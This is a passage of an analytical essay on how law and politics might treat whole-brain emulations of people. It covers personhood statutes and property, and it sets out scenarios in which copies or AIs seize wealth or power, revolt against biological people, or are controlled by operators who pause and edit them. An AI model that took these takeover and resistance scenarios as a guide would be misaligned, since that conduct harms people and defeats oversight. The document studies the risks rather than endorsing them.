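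Starting earlier would be homicide, even with Ruth's consent. Thomas Donaldson, a Californian mathematician with an inoperable brain tumour, wanted a cryonics team to freeze him before the tumour destroyed his brain, and he asked the courts to protect his helpers from prosecution. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported the state's lawyer as replying that Donaldson could put a bullet in his own heart, but that if cryonics staff did it, "That's murder one". In *Donaldson v. Lungren* (1992), the California Court of Appeal expressed sympathy but held that he had no constitutional right to be frozen alive or to have help in dying.

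Assisted-dying laws have since made a narrow exception. New York recently became the 14th US jurisdiction to allow the practice, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *New York Enacts Medical Aid in Dying* (2026). Compassion & Choices' *Medical Aid in Dying Policy Book* (2026) lists the usual conditions: the patient is a mentally capable adult, has six months or less to live, and takes the drug herself. Ohio has no such law, but Oregon, Montana and Vermont accept non-residents.

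The exception covers the drug but not the preservation. If Ruth swallows the drug and a nurse pronounces her dead before the technicians start, they are working on a corpse. If they start while she is still alive but unconscious, Oregon's law doesn't protect them. Nectome's original plan was legally doubtful for this reason. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* reports that the company expected California's assisted-dying law to cover the plan. But at the time Nectome intended to pump preservatives into clients who were anaesthetised and still alive, and California requires patients to take the drug themselves.

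Some doubt remains even if the team waits. Doctors can sometimes restart a heart minutes after it stops, so the stop isn't irreversible in the strictest sense. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026) reports that the preservation researcher Brian Wowk has argued that declaring death at that moment is a practical decision, not a biological boundary. It also reports ethicists' worry that a commercial service would test the intent of Oregon's law. Surgeons already remove organs from donors on the same understanding of death, so an Oregon court would probably accept it for Ruth.

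She could also die naturally with a team waiting nearby. In another California case, the courts stopped the state from interfering with people who left their bodies to Alcor, a cryonics organisation, as an anatomical gift. But if a death is sudden or suspicious, a coroner can hold the body and examine the brain. McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues treat such investigations as a legal barrier in *The Right to Immediate Preservation*. The team would have only about twelve minutes to begin, so even a short hold would ruin the result.

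When the copy wakes up, Ruth is still legally dead. Her heirs have her savings, and her husband is free to remarry. Judges can reverse a declaration of death when a missing person comes home, but they do so to correct a mistake, and there was no mistake about Ruth's death.

### Who controls the file

No single branch of law decides who owns a scan, because it is neither a body nor, in any obvious way, a creative work. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's supreme court held that a patient did not own cells that doctors had removed and turned into a valuable product, although he could sue them for not telling him their plans. By analogy, Ruth's heirs would have a better claim if the company went beyond what she had agreed to than if they asked for the file as her property.

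Copyright may not help the company much either. The US Copyright Office registers only works that a human created, and a faithful scan is closer to a measurement than to a work. The company would have to rely on trade-secret law, its contract with Ruth and physical possession of the file.

Marinotti and Lubin (2021), in *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, illustrate what such a contract could do with the television comedy *Upload*, in which a dying man accepts a company's terms of service on a hospital trolley and his girlfriend then pays for his upload. They point out that under California law, unequal bargaining power is not enough to void a standard-form contract. The terms must also be unfairly harsh, and a court that doesn't regard uploads as persons may not see them as harsh to anyone. Ruth's executor could partly answer this by arguing that the terms were harsh to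 Ruth herself, since she was a legal person when she signed and courts judge fairness as of that time. But the executor's job of winding up her estate may end long before anyone runs the file.

US copyright law requires a human author, so a novel written by a digital copy may not be protected. Marinotti and Lubin cite a court in Shenzhen, China, that did protect stories written by a program called Dreamwriter, but gave the rights to Tencent, the company that had made the program.

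Privacy law is little help. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to the dead, though member states may make their own rules. It does protect living people whom Ruth remembered, so her husband might have a claim over a file that records their marriage, if anyone could identify the relevant part of the file. A copy that counted as a natural person would have its own rights under the regulation, including the right to demand a copy of its data or have that data erased.

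Some American states protect a person's likeness after death. California protects a dead person's name, voice and likeness for 70 years, but only if they had commercial value when the person died, which is rare for an accountant. Tennessee's protection covers ordinary people and lasts at least ten years after death. The state also allows lawsuits over software whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission, according to the law firm Orrick. Ruth's heirs would own these rights unless she had signed them away. They could use the rights against the copy, for instance to stop it from selling recordings in what it regards as its own voice.

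### State laws that deny personhood to AI

A legal person is anything that can hold rights or duties. Under current law, a digital copy would be a thing, not a legal person. Since 2022, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills to keep software from becoming a legal person, and four of the bills have become law, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

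| State | Rule | Would it catch Ruth's copy? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | No personhood for AI or inanimate objects | Probably, but the section doesn't define AI | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | A general definition of "person", with no ban on granting personhood | Less clear | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Public bodies may neither grant nor recognise personhood in AI or inanimate objects | Probably, but the chapter doesn't define AI | Law since May 2024 |
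| Tennessee | "Person" excludes AI, software programs and machines | Yes, on its wording | Law since April 2026 |
| Ohio | AI is nonsentient and cannot be a person, spouse, owner or director | Almost certainly | Bill, with no recorded step beyond a House committee |
| Oklahoma | AI systems are not persons | Depends on how courts read "AI" | Bill, passed the House and stalled in the Senate |

The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood". According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. She was not thinking of copied humans. The word "granted" would let a copy of Ruth argue that it needs no grant, because it is Ruth and has been a person since birth.

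The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) closes that gap by forbidding public bodies, including courts, to "recognize" personhood in AI as well as to grant it. The last of its eleven categories is any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that isn't a human being, defined as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. That category fits a digital copy poorly, since biologists' domains contain organisms, not software. A judge would more likely classify the copy as AI or, based on the servers it runs on, as an inanimate object.

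Liebman's reading of North Dakota's law seems more accurate than that of AI Frontiers, which counts it as a ban. The law began as a ban, but legislators amended it into a definition that guides courts in reading the state's code. Tennessee's law is also a definition, but a much blunter one. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), the enacted version excludes AI, algorithms, software programs, hardware and "any type of machine". A brain emulation is a software program, so its wording covers one. The sponsors had other targets, including robot chief executives and chatbots standing for election, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). A sympathetic judge could use that history, and the fact that definitions in this part of Tennessee's code apply unless the context requires otherwise, to read the exclusion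 narrowly, but most judges would probably apply the plain words.

Ruth's home state, Ohio, has the most detailed proposal. The General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as software, machines or systems "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by any computational method. Legislators probably didn't have in mind a distinction between simulating those functions and reproducing them, though the copy's lawyer could argue that an emulation only reproduces them. If the bill passed, Ohio would treat the copy as nonsentient for all purposes. Its remarriage to Ruth's husband would be void. Whoever ran it would own its earnings and have to keep it under "proper oversight and control". The bill lapses if it doesn't pass before the legislature's session ends this month.

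Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2, but the Senate didn't take it up before the session ended. The bill's sponsor told HPPR that he may try again with new versions (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

Critics object mainly to the permanence of these laws. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that none of them expires or requires a scientific review, and contrasts them with Britain's standing committee on animal sentience, which advises Parliament as the evidence changes. Permanence matters more for emulations than for chatbots because the first human copy is probably decades away, and the laws will still be in force then unless legislators repeal them. Supporters reasonably want to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software, but a rule that keeps owners liable addresses this without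 settling whether the software can feel.

Courts may still limit the statutes. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project asks a judge to strike down Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026. State definitions also don't bind a federal court interpreting the US Constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees due process to "any person", which judges have long taken to include companies. But it grants citizenship only to people "born or naturalized" in the United States, and the copy was neither unless it is the same person as Ruth.

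### Companies, rivers and people

Judges have let companies own buildings without having to think that companies are alive. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, explain this by separating two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, whereas it recognises natural persons, who exist already. Where a river has gained standing, the legal person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the water, so rivers are not a third kind.

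The difference matters for the copy because the two kinds of person have different rights. A company can own things and make contracts, but it can be bought, merged and dissolved. Natural persons have rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery. Governments usually recognise them through what the United Nations calls legal identity, which begins with birth registration and ends with a death certificate. Ruth's legal identity has ended, and the copy has no birth to register to get its own.

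The copy might still act through a company. Bayern (2016) describes several ways an autonomous system could use ordinary business forms. In the best known, somebody founds a limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever the software decides, and then resigns, leaving the company with no members. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, so this arrangement may not last. More simply, a friend of Ruth's could own the company and follow the copy's instructions. The company could rent chips, sell the copy's accounting services and even buy the file, in which case the copy would direct its own legal owner for as long as the friend stayed loyal.

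According to AI Frontiers, existing law leaves open whether a non-person may run a corporation. Ohio's bill would bar non-persons from doing so, at least as officers, directors or managers. In Europe, Brensing (2026) is developing a pilot that would give AI systems a form of legal personhood through EU limited companies, without deciding whether they are conscious. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) opposes extending legal personality to AI at this stage because doing so would obscure who is accountable, and because personality based on a machine's resemblance to people would rest on an illusion. The second objection is weaker against an emulation of Ruth, because its resemblance to her comes from the structure of her brain.

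A trust could also pay the copy's bills. Many states allow a trust to serve a purpose, such as keeping a particular program running, instead of a person, but they typically enforce it for only 21 years.

### Proposals for emulated people

Kamil Muzyka is one of the few writers to have proposed rules specifically for emulations. Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, starts with three broad choices. Lawmakers could treat an emulation as property, which would let its owner freeze, rewind or erase it. They could protect it from abuse without making it a person, much as they protect livestock. Or they could make it a full person, and then they would have to decide how it relates to the original. Muzyka discusses several answers:

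- the emulation is the same person, so it keeps the original's property, rights and debts and nobody inherits;
- it is subordinate until the original dies, and then takes over the original's position;
- it is the original's ward for three to five years, then an independent adult;
- it is an adult from the start, like a fully grown descendant with the same surname but none of the original's property.

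Muzyka raises some of the objections himself. An emulation that gains its freedom when the original dies has a motive to murder the original. The ward rule would make the copy of a five-year-old a legal adult at ten. Treating the emulation as the same person fails because a company can run Ruth's file twice, but there is only one set of savings. Her heirs might also have to give back a house years after inheriting it.

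The descendant rule works best when there are several copies, and it doesn't require a court to solve the problem of personal identity. It would leave the copy free but penniless, and dependent on whoever owned the hardware. Ruth could reduce that risk by leaving money in her will to a trust or company. A short period of wardship might also help a confused new copy, if the guardian were someone other than the company running it.

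None of this is current law. Alexander and colleagues argue that treating every future AI system as an object will eventually make the law contradict itself, for example when people want to marry their companion robots, leave them money or set them free. A court would face all three requests at once if Ruth's husband asked it to give him back his wife.

### Slavery and the emulated mouse

Animal-research law covers only living animals. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, and the EU's directive on laboratory animals has a similar scope. The main American statute, the Animal Welfare Act, excludes even living mice bred for research, though separate rules cover them in federally funded laboratories. An emulated mouse is therefore outside all these laws, and a scientist could run it in constant pain without a licence.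 Sandberg's rule of treating it like a living mouse goes well beyond what they require. Where these laws cover living mice, they would apply to those that researchers record from and kill to build the emulation.

Bans on slavery look more promising for Ruth's copy. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime, and doesn't state who can be a slave. In 2012 an animal-rights group sued SeaWorld under the amendment on behalf of five orcas. A federal judge dismissed the case, holding that the amendment protects only persons. A 1926 international convention likewise defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises the powers of an owner.

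On that reading, a company that forced the copy to work would be using its own software. The copy's lawyer would have a better answer than the orcas' did, because American slavery depended on denying full legal personhood to human beings. A court that treated the lack of personhood as a defence would be accepting what the amendment was meant to end. The copy could also testify that it remembers being free. But the people the amendment freed were living members of the human species, and judges may be unwilling to extend it to a program unless Congress clearly tells them to. A court today would probably dismiss the claim, though it is much harder to guess how one would rule after years of public contact with such copies.

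Companies can change their own rules faster than legislatures can change the law. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its AI models, while saying it was highly uncertain whether they had moral status, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that protecting model welfare is dangerous because models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control. That objection doesn't fit Ruth's copy well, because the copy would care about its own welfare without being trained to. A company running the copy could adopt a rule like Anthropic's tomorrow, but it could also withdraw it, and the copy would have no standing to complain.

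## Arguments from history and bargaining about who would survive and hold power

Ruth's copy has no standing in any court today, but legislators could change that, and copies might one day elect them. Biological people would then have to worry about their own position. Robin Hanson is the best-known defender of the view that property, law and coalitions would affect what happens to both groups more than control over what copies want or can do. This view is more convincing for biological people than for copies, because copies could be paused, edited or duplicated.

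### Hanson's argument from shared law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills left to sell, so they look for friends, low prices and protection from thieves, and care much less about the residents' values. He argues that if the machines settle disputes with people under the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings whatever the machines want.

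*The Age of Em* applies the idea to copies. Biological people would at first own everything the new economy grew from, including land, shares and patents. Copies would own property too, and depend on the same courts, banks and contracts. If some copies seized biological people's assets, every other owner would learn that the courts no longer protected property. Copies would also have relatives and old friends among biological people.

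Hanson expects ageing copies to retire by running slowly, which would give biological people an ally in keeping property secure. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) gives the example of a copy that has saved $10 and costs $100 a year to run at human speed. At a thousandth of that speed it costs 10 cents a year, which 1 percent interest on its savings would cover indefinitely. The copy would experience about one week every twenty years. Much faster minds could easily rob it, so it would want secure property as much as any biological person.

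Guive Assadi makes a similar argument about AI in *The case for AI property rights*. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could easily take it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust American property rights afterwards.

He also describes three conditions under which the argument fails. A single agent far ahead of everyone else would have no partners to frighten. A group whose members coordinated perfectly could rob outsiders without having to fear one another. And if everyone expected the seizures to stop at some obvious line, owners on the safe side of it would have little to fear. Copies might meet the last two conditions, because a large copy family with shared aims would be unusually good at acting together, and the line between biological and digital owners is very obvious.

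### How long the law would have to hold

Bryan Caplan put the risk that very fast copies would seize everything at about 40 percent a year. Hanson replies in Econlib (2016) that he offered only "a reasonable hope" and can say little about what would happen after the first year or two. That is a large concession, because a biological person of thirty might expect to live another fifty years.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, make the same point about wars and revolutions. If these keep happening at their historical rate, but on digital timescales, a biological person would have to survive a great many. Suppose a society has one upheaval for every 200 years its typical member experiences, and biological people have a 99 percent chance of keeping their lives and property each time. If the typical member runs at 1,000 times human speed, fifty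 calendar years contain 250 upheavals, and the chance of coming through all of them is

0.99^250 ≈ 8 percent

At human speed, which is about as fast as the first copies could run, the chance is 99.7 percent.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers why majorities so seldom rob minorities now. Values hardly matter if any agents with courts and contracts would show the same restraint, but they matter a great deal if the restraint comes from empathy or conformity. Copies are a favourable case because they would start with their originals' empathy and habits of obeying the law, though employers might select for other traits over time.

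*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* raises a different objection to Hanson. People gain something by trading with an economy that is indifferent to them, but they would gain far more from one devoted to pleasing them. So even if law is enough for survival, values could still greatly affect how well people live.

### Retirees, aristocrats, enslaved people and colonised peoples

Hanson compares biological people to retired people, who no longer sell their labour and live partly on what they own. Younger workers could overpower retirees but don't. However, workers expect to grow old, whereas copies, as Hanson concedes, don't expect to become biological. Many retirees also depend on public pensions, which they protect from cuts by voting. Scott Alexander suggests that slow copies and biological people might gain disproportionate political power, as members of AARP, the American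 lobby for older people, have. The comparison supports the claim that biological people would survive, but it is at least as much evidence for the value of votes as for the value of property.

Like the biological people in Hanson's scenario, aristocrats owned much of an economy in which others did the work. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* notes that landowners dominated most societies until industrialisation, then lost most of their influence within one or two centuries, though many stayed rich by investing in industry. A landowner's son could also become a banker, whereas biological people could join the copies only through a scan that destroyed their brains. This history mostly suggests that biological people would live comfortably but have little power. However, many aristocrats lost their estates in the French and Russian revolutions, and some were killed.

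The closest historical comparison for copies is enslaved people. Slaveholders controlled where they lived and whom they saw, and courts treated them as property. Enslaved people could still hide their thoughts, escape or revolt. A copy can't run away from its hardware, and restoring it to an earlier state would undo any resistance. Without legal standing, having a human mind did not protect enslaved people, and it probably wouldn't protect copies either.

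The same history also suggests a danger to biological people. In 1804, after enslaved people in Haiti had won their war against France, their leader Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained. Assadi concludes that denying rights to AIs would encourage them to unite against people. The argument seems at least as strong for copies, who would remember having had rights.

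Colonised peoples faced newcomers with better weapons, but their fates varied. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. In Tasmania, settlers killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants in a short war and deported survivors. Assadi thinks the settlers had no authority there to negotiate with. He expects one society to seize everything from another mainly when it is very powerful, the two meet suddenly, and they share no legal system. Copies would start out within their originals' legal system, so Tasmania is a poor guide to the copies' early years.

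That could change if the two groups lived apart. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson expects the copies to live in dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to biological people, "at least for a while". Separate cities could develop separate laws. Mixing the two groups' institutions, as Hanson recommends in *The Age of Em*, would reduce this risk.

A shared legal system did not protect the Cherokee from losing their land. They had treaties with the United States, and many had taken up the kind of farming that Thomas Jefferson's government wanted. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws did not apply on Cherokee land, but the federal government still forced them west. Assadi argues that the removal hurt Americans, because other tribes trusted American offers less and the wars that followed were worse. Even so, the harm was not enough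 to make Americans return the land.

Assadi's example of Soviet Russia has a similar weakness. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and tried to eliminate private trade, and the economy collapsed. Lenin then allowed some private trade again, which fits the argument from property. But the old industrialists did not get their largest factories back. A stronger group can take what it wants and then restore secure property for everyone else, so Hanson's argument gives a reason for restraint but does not guarantee it.

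### Getting richer while owning less

Biological people could lose their dominant position without any seizure. Suppose their wealth, after spending, grows at a rate h each year, while all the wealth in the economy grows at g. If they start with wealth H₀ and a share s₀ of the total, then after t years

wealth = H₀ × (1 + h)^t

share = s₀ × ((1 + h) ÷ (1 + g))^t

When h is positive but smaller than g, biological people's wealth grows without limit while their share of total wealth falls towards zero. Hanson expects both trends. The table assumes that biological people own everything at the start, that total wealth grows at 45 percent a year, as output does in his formal model, and that their own wealth grows at 20 percent because they spend much of their returns.

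| Years | Biological people's wealth | Total wealth | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 41 | 15% |
| 20 | 38 | 1,688 | 2.3% |
| 30 | 237 | 69,350 | 0.3% |

Whether they should worry depends on what they want to buy. If medicines and houses stay at the same price, people with 38 times their old wealth would live very well. But nobody can make much more land, and if its price rises as fast as total wealth, those same people could buy only 2.3 percent as much of it after 20 years as at the start. People who owned their farms outright would be safe, but renters could be priced out by demand for data centres.

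Taxes could do more damage than prices. If a legislature taxed all wealth at 17 percent a year, an investor whose wealth had been growing at 45 percent would still gain about 20 percent a year. Biological people, whose wealth had been growing at 20 percent, would lose about 0.4 percent a year. The tax would break no property law and single out no group. Hanson's argument gives biological people little protection here, because the tax would not make copies fear for their own property as a seizure would.

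They would need political allies. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of copy families to dominate politics. If no coalition had a secure majority, biological people could be useful partners, though wealth alone may not be enough to make them so. As *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues about AI, replacing human labour reduces society's incentives to care about people.

### How one voter could win an election

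In a hypothetical town with 10,000 voters, 5,200 support the mayor and 4,800 support the challenger. Nora, one of the challenger's supporters, has a harmless scan and starts 401 copies of herself. If each copy has a vote, the challenger wins by 5,201 to 5,200.

A copy might cost $65,200 an hour to run today, so Nora would pay about $26 million for each hour she ran enough copies to win. If the town required voters to live there for 30 days first, she would pay $18.8 billion. But if a copy cost a dollar an hour, the whole month would cost less than $300,000.

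| Rule | Votes for the challenger | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 5,201 | Nora's side wins | Anyone who can afford copies can buy an election |
| One vote per copy family | 4,800 | The mayor wins | Copies with long, separate lives have almost no say |
| At most one copy each, with a vote | 4,801 | The mayor wins | Officials must find hidden copies |

Under the family rule, Nora and her copies could each cast 1/402 of a vote, so they would not all have to agree. That seems fair the day after copying, but it is much less fair to a copy that has spent thirty years raising its own children. In Hanson's scenario, a trillion copies descended from a thousand originals would share a thousand votes, while biological people would have billions. Copies who did nearly all the work would have strong reasons to overturn such a constitution.

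With a limit on copying, Nora would have to persuade 400 other supporters of the challenger to each make a copy, and the mayor's supporters could do the same in response. But richer voters could still afford copies more easily. Bostrom and Shulman think societies would have to either regulate the mass production of minds or change the rule of one person, one vote. They also think governments would need some power to monitor privately owned computers.

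Hanson thinks a vote for every copy would work badly, and considers weighting votes by speed. This would stop someone from gaining votes by turning one fast copy into many slow ones. But Nora, or anyone else who could pay for more hardware, could still get more votes. Officials would also need intrusive monitoring to check how fast each copy ran.

A better compromise might be to let a copy's vote grow from a small fraction to a full vote over eighteen years, the time most children wait. The law would have to count calendar years, because a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would experience eighteen years in less than a week. But the calendar wait would feel like 18,000 years to that copy. The law cannot treat people who live at different speeds equally in both calendar time and experienced time.

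### Minds that need less or gain more

Copying would make resources, as well as votes, hard to share equally. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) start from the possibility of "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more well-being from the same resources than people do. Such minds might need few resources to run or experience many years of life in one calendar year. Engineers might also design minds with more intense pleasures, or with wishes that are very easy to satisfy. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, then under many moral theories the digital minds would have priority when energy was scarce.

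Common political principles would then work against biological people. Suppose a government divides $1 trillion a year equally among 50 million people, giving each $20,000. If 950 million copies join the scheme, everyone gets $1,000, which might be enough to run a very cheap copy but not to keep a biological person alive. Distributing the money according to benefit would be worse for biological people, because it would go wherever it bought the most life.

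Shulman and Bostrom argue that limits on reproduction need not discriminate against digital minds. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, they suggest, governments would limit human reproduction too, perhaps with quotas or by making parents deposit enough money to support each child. They make the same argument about voting. If biological people could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would probably change to stop them from winning elections that way.

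Their argument about resources does not yet apply to copies of people. The $571 million needed to run one copy for a year would give more than 28,000 people $20,000 each. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, the yearly cost of a copy would fall to $20,000 in about 26 years. A faithful copy would also have ordinary human pleasures, so it could have stronger claims than a person only if it were cheap to run or ran fast. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticises the paper for blurring a related distinction between one mind that gains more than a person and a large group of minds that together outweigh people.

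For the long run, Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and people get 0.01 percent. Someone who cared only about total well-being would lose almost nothing. People might find the compromise at least 90 percent as good as having everything, because the economy would be so much larger. As in the table of wealth shares, they would hold a tiny fraction of an enormous total.

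The hard part is keeping the bargain once people are too weak to enforce it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve it. They compare people to other protected minorities, including the elderly and the British royal family. This solution depends on controlling what digital minds want, and Hanson hoped good law would make such control unnecessary.

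### Chomanski's market in protection

Copies have a more immediate problem: someone else runs their hardware. Chomanski uses a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if the first needs something to flourish, can get it only from the second, and the second is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so it falls when more independent suppliers exist or when rules limit what a supplier may do.

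In Chomanski's main thought experiment, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to save a frozen embryo. The child will have a good chance of a decent life, but Balthasar alone will control an implant that can alter the child's personality or kill the child. Accepting would be fine if everyone always acted justly, and wrong if everyone were cruel. In the real world, he argues, the answer depends on whether institutions give people like Balthasar selfish reasons to behave well.

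He doubts that a single authority could do this. Officials can be selfish or ignorant too, and he cites studies that found child-protection investigations had no effect on children's well-being. Voters might not know or care enough about copies to correct bad policies. He prefers competing security firms. Copies would pay these firms from their earnings and leave if the service was poor. Copies could also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes. People who expected to survive as emulations could sign contracts with such firms before the scan.

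This works only if copies can pay and leave. If AI does most work for less than a copy's running costs, a copy without savings could not pay a security firm. Leaving would also be difficult at first, because few companies would have 20,000 suitable chips to spare. Moving a copy's 3.5 petabytes would take just over three days at 100 gigabits a second. Even after the move, the old host could keep the file and run it again.

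Competition between jurisdictions could also lower standards. Chomanski admits in a footnote about emulated animals that jurisdictions might narrow their definition of abuse to attract research, and that he isn't sure how to solve this. The same could happen with human copies if their operators choose where to run them, because competition would then favour the places where copies are cheapest to run. Shipowners have long registered ships in countries with light rules, and sailors have little say in the choice. If copies can choose freely, competition should instead favour places that treat them well.

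The danger is greater if, as Hanson expects, the most permissive places come to dominate the world economy. Hanson adds in Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* that copies may resent or even retaliate against places that tried to hold them back. Chomanski's market therefore needs minimum rules that every jurisdiction enforces, including a right to leave and a duty for the old host to delete its files. Those rules would reintroduce part of the central authority he distrusts.

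### Making peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) offer people a self-interested reason to grant AIs rights. They argue that under current law, people and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The following numbers illustrate each side's payoffs.

| Choice | If the other side keeps the peace | If the other side attacks |
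|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the basic private rights that companies have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A mere right not to suffer needless harm would change little. Contracts allow a long series of small trades that both sides lose if they fight. If this trade adds V to each side's payoff from mutual peace, keeping the peace becomes the best response to a peaceful opponent when

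3 + V > 5

so V must be greater than 2. Attack is still the best response to an attacker, since 1 is better than 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable only if each side trusts the other to keep it.

This fits copies better than AI in one respect. A copy would start with its original's understanding of contracts and familiar motives for keeping them. It might also want things that only biological people could provide, such as the company of its husband or children. Assadi notes that Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to buy human labour, whereas his own argument doesn't require trade. Copies might want to trade with particular people long after they stopped needing human labour in general.

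Copies also create a problem for contracts, because a lender whose borrower becomes 402 people faces the same question as Marta's bank. Salib discusses how to tell individual AIs apart in AXRP's *44* (2025), and contracts with copies would need a similar method. Making all the copies liable for each other's debts would protect the lender, but would also let one reckless copy ruin the rest.

A more basic problem is that bargaining only helps those who can offer or threaten something. The first few copies would be expensive, slow and easy to switch off, and AI might do their work for less. Biological people could attack them with almost no risk and little lost trade. Shulman and Bostrom similarly criticize moral theories based on bargaining for coming close to "might makes right" and giving no guidance to people who want to help the weak. Salib and Goldstein's approach could protect biological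 people from powerful copies, but early copies would have to rely on biological people's sympathy or principles.

### Legal rights under an operator's control

Suppose a legislature gives copies the right to own property, refuse work and sue. An operator who controls a copy's hardware can still defeat each right without openly breaking the law:

- if the copy decides to sue, the operator can restore it to the previous morning, before it made the decision;
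- if it has a court hearing on Tuesday, the operator can pause it until Wednesday and blame a fault;
- if it refuses a contract, the operator can start 1,000 instances, try a different argument on each, and show the court the one that signed.

Outsiders would see only a copy that had apparently agreed and had no complaints. Bostrom and Shulman warn that even informed consent would not reliably protect digital minds, especially if somebody had engineered that consent or if one unusually compliant mind could be copied into a vast underclass.

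Editing the copies' minds would be worse than any of these. Scott Alexander accepts that biological people could survive in Hanson's world "at least for a while" by living on their investments, but he worries more about the copies. An employer might control a worker's reward centres, the brain areas that produce pleasure and motivation, which he considers worse than slavery. Such a worker might never want to use a legal right. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that breaks, wandering thoughts and relationships make people more productive, so the best workers would not be thoughtless. That may be true of profitable workers, but it would not protect copies from an operator who values obedience more than profit.

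The most direct protection is to take control of the hardware away from the operator. Anders Sandberg has proposed that copies should own the machines they run on or have legal protection for them, with encryption and tamper-resistant equipment as possible safeguards. Chomanski objects that the people who enforce such rules could abuse their power too. Dividing the access keys among several independent guardians would reduce that danger, because no one of them could pause, copy or edit the mind alone. In an emergency, though, they might take too long to agree on a pause.

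Inspectors would still have to look for hidden copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest digital inspectors that would report any crime and forget everything else, like Shulman's treaty inspectors. They also point out that attackers have more to gain from a digital population than a biological one, because they could replace the digital minds and put the intact hardware to work for themselves, whereas killing a country's people destroys its workforce.

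They also suggest guarding against editing by letting an earlier saved state of a mind see the effects of a proposed change and veto it. A copy whose loyalty had been altered might defend the alteration, but its earlier self could still object. This would work only if someone other than the operator kept the earlier file and had a computer to run it on.
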